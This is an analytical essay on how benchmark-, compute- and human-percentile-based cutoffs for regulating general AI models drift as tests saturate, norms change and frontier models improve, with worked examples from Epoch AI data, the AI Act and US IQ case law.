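This happens on the quantitative section of the GRE, the American entrance exam for graduate school. According to ETS's *GRE General Test Interpretive Data* (2025), the top score of 170 is only at the 91st percentile, because about 9% of test-takers achieve it. A score of 169 is at the 86th. If these test-takers were the skilled adults in Morris and colleagues' scale, a model with 170 would be Expert, one with 169 would be only Competent, and no model could score high enough to be Exceptional.

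With scores this close together, a few errors in the answer key can change whether a model meets the cutoff. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had experts check 5,700 MMLU questions and estimated that 6.5% of all questions in the benchmark are faulty. Some have the wrong answer in the key, while others have two correct options or leave out necessary information. At that rate, a test of 50 questions would contain about three faulty ones.

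Suppose 200 skilled adults take a 50-question test. Evaluators correct the answer key before marking the adults' answers, but the model's score comes from a public leaderboard that still uses the old key. The percentiles count each tie as half a win.

| Score | Adults with this score | Model's percentile at this score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70 | 82.5th |
| 49 | 60 | 50th |
| 48 | 40 | 25th |
| 47 or less | 30 | Below the 15th |

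A model that answers everything correctly should be at the 82.5th percentile. If the old answer key has one error, the model drops to the 50th percentile. If it has two, the model drops to the 25th and no longer counts as competent. In the earlier sample, with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 12, losing one point would move the 66-point model only from the 69th percentile to the 66th.

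Marking the model and the adults with the same key reduces the problem of mislabelled questions. If they all give the right answer to a mislabelled question, they all lose a point and the ranks don't change. But if some of the adults mistakenly give the answer in the key, they gain a point over everyone who answers correctly.

### Why rankings fail first

Ranking the best models requires precision at the top of the scale, where a saturated test has the least. Suppose five models are equally good and each has a true score of 95% on a test of 1,000 questions. If their chance errors are independent, the highest of the five scores will be about 95.8% on average and the lowest about 94.2%. A rule that applied only to the highest scorer would then choose one of the five at random. Even a model with a true score of 94.5% would score higher than one with a true score of 95% about 31% of the time.

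The top models' scores can differ by only a few questions, as they do on MMLU's virology section. Gema and colleagues checked 100 questions there and found 57 faulty. Ten models were compared on the other 43, and Llama 3.1 405B, which had ranked eighth among them on the full set, tied for first with three others. Those four models each answered 40 questions correctly (93%), and the last-place model answered 37.

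*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that rankings also shift on five newer benchmarks for AI agents when problems found by an automated audit are removed.

A rule can avoid depending on exact rank by covering every model that scores within 5 points of the best. Near the ceiling, however, 5 points can represent a large difference in ability, so the rule can include models much weaker than the best one. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, models scoring 99% and 94% are 1.84 units of ability apart, while models scoring 60% and 55% are only 0.20 units apart.

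The AI Act's phrase "match or exceed" has a similar problem. If "match" means that no test can detect a difference, a saturated benchmark would put many weaker models in the stricter tier. If it means an equal or higher score, which models are included depends on chance.

Capability scales are less vulnerable to saturation because they combine many benchmarks. Saturated benchmarks add little information about the strongest models but still help place weaker ones, and harder benchmarks separate the strongest. A low cutoff on such a scale remains well measured as long as someone tests new models on the older benchmarks.

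### What happens when a harder test replaces the old one

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro. But the best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, starting before the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some reject correct solutions, and others accept incomplete ones. A regulator that had switched to SWE-bench Pro on OpenAI's advice would soon have needed a third test.

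Each kind of cutoff has to be rebuilt differently. For a criterion-referenced mark, a panel like Angoff's can rate the new questions before any model takes them. ADeLe is meant to remove the need for a panel, since it places any question on its existing scales. A human percentile can't be set until a new sample of people takes the test. If scores rise as fast as they did on SWE-bench Pro, models may be close to the test's ceiling by the time the human baseline is ready.

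When a new test replaces a saturated one, the ranking starts over with the models that someone has run on the new test. A reference model that its developer has withdrawn can't be among them.

A harder test can also be the wrong replacement for a saturated one. Developers want tests that separate their newest models, but a generality cutoff may lie far below those models. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. If the old test still separates models near the cutoff, the regulator would do better to replace it with new questions of the same difficulty.

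### Converting an old pass mark to a new test

A regulator that changes tests can use equating to convert the old pass mark into a score on the new test that requires the same ability, instead of setting a new mark from scratch.

In the simplest design listed in *Educational Measurement* (2026), the same group takes both tests. If different groups take the two tests, an average of 80% on one and 40% on the other could mean that the second test is harder or that the second group is weaker. *equate Package Vignette*, a guide to equating software, explains that giving both groups a third test can separate these two possibilities. AI models are well suited to taking both tests because they don't get tired and normally don't remember the first one.

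Suppose three models take an old test and a new one, and both tests have a slope of 1. The response curve converts each score P into the model's distance above or below the test's difficulty, ln(P / (1 − P)). For each model, the distance on the old test minus the distance on the new one is how much harder the new test is.

| Model | Old test | New test | Estimated difference in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
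| A | 62% | 18% | 2.0 units |
| B | 73% | 27% | 2.0 units |
| C | 82% | 38% | 2.0 units |

The old pass mark of 75% corresponds to an ability 1.1 units above the old test's difficulty. That ability is 0.9 units below the new test's difficulty, where the curve gives a score of 29%. The new pass mark of 29% therefore requires the same ability as before.

Equating works badly if the regulator waits until the old test has saturated. Suppose the old test has 100 questions, and the only model to take both tests scores 99% on the old one and 93% on the new one. These scores also give a difference of 2.0 units and a new pass mark of 29%. But if the model misses one more question on the old test, its score there falls to 98%, the estimated difference falls to 1.3 units, and the new pass mark rises to 45%. If model B had missed one more question on the old test, the pass mark based on its scores would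 have risen only from 29% to 30%.

### When the chain breaks

Epoch AI's data contain a real example of a weak link. They include scores on three mathematics tests, which are GSM8K, practice problems from a mathematics competition, and the much harder FrontierMath. No model has a score on both GSM8K and FrontierMath, so any comparison between those two that uses only these three tests has to rely on scores on the competition problems.

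The five models tested on both benchmarks scored between 82% and 92% on GSM8K but between 1% and 7% on the competition problems. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored highest of the five on GSM8K and tied for lowest on the competition problems.

If both slopes were 1, the five models' estimates of the difference in difficulty would range from 4.7 to 7.0 units. A pass mark of 75% on GSM8K would then correspond to between 0.3% and 2.7% on the competition problems, which is useless as a pass mark because a model could reach it with one lucky answer. Epoch AI's index also uses many other benchmarks, so it doesn't depend on this link alone.

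Errors also accumulate when a rule changes tests repeatedly. If each conversion has an independent standard error of 0.3 units, four conversions have a combined standard error of 0.6. A pass mark of 50% on the last test could easily have been 35% or 65%.

The chain can break completely when developers stop using old tests. In these data, no model released after September 2024 has a GSM8K score. Testing today's leading models on GSM8K would hardly improve the link, because nearly all of them would score close to the maximum. The most useful models for equating are of middling ability, missing some questions on the old test and answering some correctly on the new one.

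Developers have little reason to publish such results, because they prefer to advertise their newest models on the hardest tests. A regulator would probably have to run both the old and new tests itself, while the old one still separates models near the cutoff. Models with downloadable weights would be safest to use, since the regulator could keep its own copies and run them again when the test next changes.

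## Which cutoffs stay fixed as models improve

Linking each new test to the old one can keep a cutoff usable after benchmarks saturate, but the cutoff may still move for other reasons. Whether it has moved depends on what the rule-maker wanted to keep the same.

The easiest thing to keep fixed is the cutoff's wording, which changes only if someone amends the rule. A rule-maker can also fix the capability a model needs to reach the cutoff, or the share of models the cutoff covers, such as the top fifth. Fixed wording doesn't guarantee that either of these will stay the same.

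The score a cutoff requires and the share of models that reach it can't both stay fixed while developers keep releasing better models. A regulator who leaves the required score unchanged will cover a growing share of models, and one who wants to keep the share constant has to raise the score. The only exception is progress that moves no models across the cutoff, such as improvements to models that were already above it.

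### "GPT-5 level" or "within 10 points of the best"

The Epoch Capabilities Index makes it possible to measure this conflict. The table applies two possible cutoffs to Epoch AI's September 2026 scores for models released since early 2023.

| | 7 August 2025 | 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | 150 (GPT-5) | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) |
| Models at GPT-5's level or above | 1 of 155 (under 1%) | 41 of 230 (18%) |
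| Cutoff for "within 10 points of the best" | 140 | 152.5 |
| Models within 10 points of the best | 24 of 155 (15%) | 31 of 230 (13%) |

The "GPT-5 level" cutoff stays at 150 because GPT-5 is one of the scale's anchors, and the share of models it covers rises from almost nothing to nearly a fifth. The "within 10 points of the best" cutoff covers roughly the same share at both dates, but none of the 24 models above it in August 2025, including GPT-5, was still above it 13 months later.

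According to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174, which raised the cutoff further, to 164. A model scoring 152 would have been the best in the world when GPT-5 led, but is now 12 points below the cutoff.

A cutoff that rises with new models can separate similar models arbitrarily. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 152.2. The cutoff was 146.2 when Anthropic released the model in February 2026, so the rule would have covered it until 9 June, when Claude Fable 5 raised the cutoff to 152.5. One week later, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. The rule would never have covered that model, which scores 152.0. The gap between Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

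How long a model stays above a rolling cutoff is easy to estimate. If the cutoff is w points below the best model, a new model starts g points behind the best, and the best score rises by r points a year, the time in years is:

(w − g) / r

Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024 (r = 14). At that rate, a new leader (g = 0) stays within 10 points of the best score for about eight and a half months. GPT-5 stayed within 10 points for almost exactly that long, until GPT-5.5 Pro passed 160 in April 2026. A model released 5 points behind the leader stays within range for about four months, so its developer could avoid the rule by delaying the release until autumn.

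The rise from 140 to 164 is also large in practical terms. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relation still holds, a gain of 24 points is 4.8 doublings, or a factor of 28. A rule that at first covered models with a time horizon of at least half an hour would now cover only those with a horizon of at least about 14 hours.

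Even the fixed cutoff needs updating, because Epoch AI keeps refitting the index. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September their scores were 162.5 and 161.7. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166, but the November newsletter gives it 169. A regulator who had set a cutoff of 161 points to match Claude Fable 5 would have had to change it to 162.5 to keep requiring the same capability.

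### How many models a computation threshold covers

The same trade-off appears in rules based on training computation. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) compares fixed thresholds with "frontier-connected" ones, which cover any model trained with, for example, at least a tenth of the computation used in the largest training run so far.

Their historical counts include 10^23 FLOP, which the European Commission now uses as its sign of a general-purpose model.

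| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^23 FLOP, total so far | 2 | 9 | 29 | 54 |
| New models within a factor of ten of the largest | 7 | 19 | 16 | 11 |

These counts come from a database of notable models, so they leave out many others, especially small ones. The true number above 10^23 FLOP was probably higher.

To forecast later years, Kumar and Manning assume that the computation available for AI grows about fourfold each year. They allocate 30% to 40% of it to training models that developers release, and divide this share among large and small models in the same pattern as from 2017 to 2023. The table gives the median results of 1,000 simulations for 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk.

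| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^25 FLOP, total so far | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Increase during the year | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| New models within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The 165 includes every model from earlier years, so the fair comparison for 2028 is between the 48 new models covered by the fixed threshold and the 15 covered by the frontier-connected one. Even counting only new models, the fixed threshold covers more each year, while the frontier-connected count is flat.

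The ranges around these medians are wide, at 103 to 306 for the total in 2028 and 7 to 35 for the frontier-connected count. When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020–2023, their ranges included all the actual counts, though some were close to the edge. I trust the direction of both trends much more than the numbers.

The frontier-connected threshold keeps the count stable, but it rises as the largest models use more compute. The median forecast has three models above 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2028, which would put the threshold above 10^27. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP, more than any model in the 2024 figures, would then be far below it.

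A cutoff set at a fixed amount of computation doesn't correspond to a fixed level of capability either, because developers learn to reach the same capability with less computation. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given capability halves every year. After about 3.3 years, a model that would have taken 10^23 FLOP takes only 10^22, so a cutoff of 10^23 FLOP exempts it even though it is as capable as an older model that the cutoff covered.

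### Whether a human percentile is fixed

A cutoff of "at least the median skilled adult" stays fixed only if people's abilities, the kinds of people in the reference group, the tasks, and the conditions under which people do them all stay the same. Human abilities change much more slowly than AI models, but the other three can change even when abilities don't.

IQ tests are the best evidence on whether abilities are stable, since psychologists have compared people with norm groups for about a century. The publisher of an IQ test gives it to a large sample, sets the sample's average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, and compares everyone who takes the test later with that sample. In the United States, scores rose by about 3 points a decade for most of that century, which is called the Flynn effect after James Flynn. At that rate, the average person scores about 104.5 against norms set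 15 years earlier.

Many rules treat an IQ of 70 as the upper limit for intellectual disability. If scores follow a bell curve, about 228 people in 10,000 score 70 or below with new norms, but only about 107 do with norms that are 15 years old. Keeping the old norms means a score of 70 still takes the same answers, but the share of people at or below it falls by more than half. New norms restore that share by giving fewer points for the same answers.

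Scores can change abruptly when a test's norms are updated. Kanaya, Scullin and Ceci (2003) studied American children whose schools retested them for special education. *Longitudinal IQ Trends in Children Diagnosed with Emotional Disturbance* reports that those who had scored about 15 points below average lost about 5 points when they moved from an old test to its replacement. The drop came from the new norms, but diagnoses of intellectual disability still rose significantly.

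The rise in IQ scores may now be slowing. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) reports results from 186 people who took both the 2008 and 2024 versions of a leading adult IQ test, some taking the old version first and others the new one. They averaged 101.6 on the old version and 99.7 on the new one, a difference of 1.9 points over about 16 years, or only 1.2 points a decade. A separate comparison of 98 sixteen-year-olds gave the same rate.

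Either rate would change an AI cutoff only slightly. Three IQ points is a fifth of a standard deviation. In the earlier sample of skilled adults, whose scores averaged 60 with a standard deviation of 12, the median would rise from 60 to 62.4 in ten years, or to 61 at the slower rate. The model that scored 66 would pass in every case. The drift is also smaller than the sampling error of a 30-person baseline, which is about 4 points in either direction. A broad population's abilities are therefore stable enough to use for a fixed cutoff, though not strictly stable.

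Abilities can also fall. Winter and colleagues note that American nine-year-olds lost 5 points in reading and 7 in mathematics on a national school test during the pandemic. Ability at the cutoff may also change differently from average ability. Platt and colleagues (2019), whom Winter and colleagues cite, tested more than 10,000 American adolescents and found that IQ rose by 3.5 points a decade among those with IQs above 130 but fell by 4.9 among those below 70.

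### What happens when the norms decide a case

Small drifts matter a great deal to people near a cutoff. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court banned the execution of intellectually disabled people. It left the states to determine who qualifies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026). The main American professional association for intellectual disability recommends correcting for old norms by subtracting 0.3 points from an IQ score for each year since the test's publisher collected them.

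Winter and colleagues describe a man they call Jerome D., who is on death row in a state that requires an adjusted IQ of 75 or below. In 2024, he scored 80 on a test whose norms were 16.5 years old.

| Assumed drift | Correction | Adjusted IQ | Meets the state's IQ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points a decade | 5 points | 75 | Yes |
| 1.2 points a decade | 2 points | 78 | No |

His answers are the same in both rows, so whether the state may execute him could depend on an estimate of how fast other people's scores have changed. (He also met the other two criteria, which concern everyday functioning and signs before adulthood.)

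Courts have been reluctant to decide such cases on a single number. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court rejected a Florida rule that barred defendants with IQ scores above 70 from presenting other evidence of disability. The rule did not account for the test's margin of error. In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the Court held that a score of 74 meant a range of 69 to 79, so the Texas court had to consider how the defendant coped with daily life.

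*Hamm v. Smith* concerned an Alabama man with five IQ scores between 72 and 78. The state's definition of intellectual disability requires a score of 70 or below. A lower court considered the margins of error, his school records and his everyday abilities, and found him intellectually disabled. The Supreme Court had agreed to decide how courts should weigh several scores together, but in May 2026 it dismissed the case without doing so. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, concurring, noted that no party claimed there was a single correct method.

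An AI regulator will have the same difficulty with models near a cutoff. GLM-5.2's index score of 152.0 has a 90% interval of 150.2 to 154.0, so nobody can say with confidence which side of 152.5 it's on. A sensible regulator would follow *Hall* and treat a score within its margin of error of the cutoff as a reason to look at more evidence.

But regulators should consider what the correction for old norms is for before copying it. Alabama's definition depends on whether someone's intellectual functioning is "significantly subaverage", which is a comparison with their contemporaries. Updating the norms preserves that comparison. A generality cutoff is for judging whether a model can do many tasks competently, and improvement in people doesn't change whether it can.

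### Changes in the group, the tasks and the conditions

The average ability of all adults changes slowly, but the membership of a skilled group can change within a few years. Suppose AI takes over routine translation and the weaker half of translators leave the profession. The median of those who remain is the old 75th percentile. If their scores follow the bell curve in the earlier example, the median rises from 60 to 68 even though no translator has improved, and the model with 66 points no longer counts as competent.

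The median can also fall if AI tools attract novices. If there are half as many novices as existing translators, and all of them are weaker than the existing translators, the new median is the old 25th percentile, about 52 points. For a percentile of skilled adults, I think the weakest of the four assumptions is that the group's membership stays the same, because AI is most likely to change the membership of the professions that evaluators want to compare it with.

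The tasks tend to change too. Morris and colleagues want testers to keep adding tasks to their benchmark, and regulators have to replace saturated tests. Even IQ tests, which are meant to be comparable, change. Winter and colleagues point out that the publisher cut the number of subtests in the main IQ score from ten to seven and dropped arithmetic, and that scores on different subtests have drifted at different rates. Part of the apparent slowdown in the Flynn effect may therefore come from changes to the test. Comparing a new human baseline with an old one on different tasks will have the same problem.

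A human-referenced cutoff also depends on whether the people tested use AI. If skilled adults average 60 points unaided and 72 with an AI assistant, a model that scores 66 passes only if the cutoff is the unaided average. A cutoff defined only as "the median professional" will move from the unaided figure towards the assisted one as AI becomes a normal part of the job. METR's difficulty in finding developers willing to work without AI suggests that this has largely happened in software.

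Relying on AI could also make people worse at working without it. Suppose this lowers the pass mark based on unaided people by half a standard deviation, from 60 to 54. A model that scores 55, which used to fail, would now count as competent. Nobody knows how large this loss of skill will be in most professions, and people who learn from their AI tools may improve. AI assistance raises the pass mark and loss of skill lowers it, so the pass mark could drift either way if the rule doesn't specify whether people can use AI during the test.

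Standards taken from a workplace can also change as models improve. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two models at the top of its index. If Epoch AI starts to expect more from employees because they have better AI tools, "as good as an employee" will become a harder test, even if the wording stays the same.

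### A dated, frozen sample

A rule-maker can stop most of this drift by fixing the sample. The rule would refer to the median score of a particular group of adults whom evaluators tested in 2026, on listed questions and with listed tools, instead of "the median skilled adult". Later changes in the profession or its tools would then not affect the pass mark.

A human reference sample is expensive. The 2024 adult IQ test has norms from 2,020 people, who were tested between February 2023 and January 2024. That was one test with one kind of reference group, whereas a generality cutoff might need lawyers, programmers, translators and many others. If 500 people in each of ten professions took tests for eight hours at $50 an hour, their pay alone would be $2 million.

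The greater difficulty comes when the questions need replacing. Evaluators can't test the adults of 2026 on new questions as they were then, because those people will have aged, changed jobs and got used to new tools. But evaluators can equate the old and new tests by giving both to a new group of people, who don't need to be as able as the original sample. Old questions that have leaked into AI training data can often still be used for this, since most people won't have seen them.

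Such a link needs far fewer people than a new baseline. The comparison of IQ tests used 186 people. With the usual standard deviation of 15 and the reported correlation of 0.92 between the two tests, the margin of error on the 1.9-point difference is about 0.9 points. The link is precise enough near the average, but much less precise at the 99th percentile, because only one or two of the 186 people would score that high.

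Evaluators could also test the original human sample on twice as many questions as they need and keep half of them secret. The secret half would then have its own human baseline, though storing it safely for ten years may be difficult.

A frozen human-referenced cutoff becomes harder to interpret over time, and money can't fix that. Human comparisons are appealing mainly because everyone understands them, but in 2046 few people will have a clear idea of what the median lawyer of 2026 could do. By then the pass mark will be a fixed score with a historical explanation. That's fine for a generality cutoff, but an employer who wants to know whether a model is better than lawyers at that time will need a new sample of lawyers.

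### Changing a cutoff on purpose

Many rules are meant to be revised. As adopted in 2024, Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds for systemic risk when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. Kumar and Manning note that the threshold can go up or down. The 10^23 figure for general-purpose models is easier to change because it appears only in the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

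California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2025, defines a frontier model by a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update that definition, and the legislature decides whether to adopt the recommendation. This is slower than the European procedure, but it makes an unnoticed change less likely.

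Burden and colleagues also advise regulators to periodically recalibrate the threshold for general-purpose models, using new performance data and current policy aims, and to consider publishing the threshold and the reasons for it. They designed their approach to stay relevant for about two years.

Publishing the reasons is good advice, because regulators can revise a threshold for very different reasons. If Epoch AI refits its index or a test gets harder, regulators can change the number to keep the required capability the same. If legislators decide that weaker models also deserve oversight, they can openly lower the required capability. A regulator may also raise the threshold just because too many models now pass it, and in that case recalibrating on performance data is risky.

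Four of the fifteen models that Burden and colleagues tested pass a cutoff of 4.0. If developers released fifteen successors, each scoring exactly one unit higher than its predecessor, eight would pass. A regulator who wanted only four to pass would have to raise the cutoff to about 5.0, and the original 14-billion-parameter model, which passed with 4.13, would then fail by a wide margin. If the regulator did this every two years, the rule would in effect cover the top four of each fifteen models, however carefully the regulator had first justified 4.0 by the difficulty of the tasks.

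When a regulator revises a threshold, it also has to decide whether to reassess existing models or let them keep the status they had on release. Reassessment treats equally capable models alike, but a developer may then face new duties for a model it has already sold to thousands of customers. Advance notice of revisions would help, since companies plan large training runs months ahead.

### Restricting general systems or supervising the leaders

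The purpose of a rule determines which kind of drift does harm. Suppose a law forbids general AI systems from operating certain equipment unsupervised, because a system that can do many things is hard to test for every use. The model that scored 152 is no easier to test after another model scores 174. If the cutoff rises with the best models, the law exempts more capable models every year and gradually permits the unsupervised use it was meant to prevent. This law needs a fixed cutoff, and it should cover more models as more models become general.

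Kumar and Manning warn that a fixed threshold could strain regulators and burden a growing number of developers. They suggest, among other responses, making the duties lighter for less risky models while increasing the regulator's capacity. For a rule about generality, this seems better than raising the cutoff, because a company can fill in a short form for a routine model while the model is still correctly classified as general.

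A rule for supervising the leading developers needs a cutoff that rises as the best models improve. A fixed cutoff of "GPT-5 level" would have covered one model in August 2025 and 41 a year later, many of them well behind the best. A cutoff set 10 points below the best model's score avoids this, but regulators' workload could still vary, because the number of models within that range depends on how close the competition is. If one developer pulled 11 points ahead, the rule would cover only that developer's model.

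Kumar and Manning say the choice between fixed and frontier-connected thresholds depends partly on whether the risk comes from the absolute size of a model's training or from its size relative to the frontier. A legislature worried about both can use two cutoffs, as the AI Act does by having one tier for general-purpose models and another for the most advanced ones. The model at 152 would then leave the stricter tier when the frontier advanced, but the basic duties would still apply to it for as long as it could do the same wide range of tasks.
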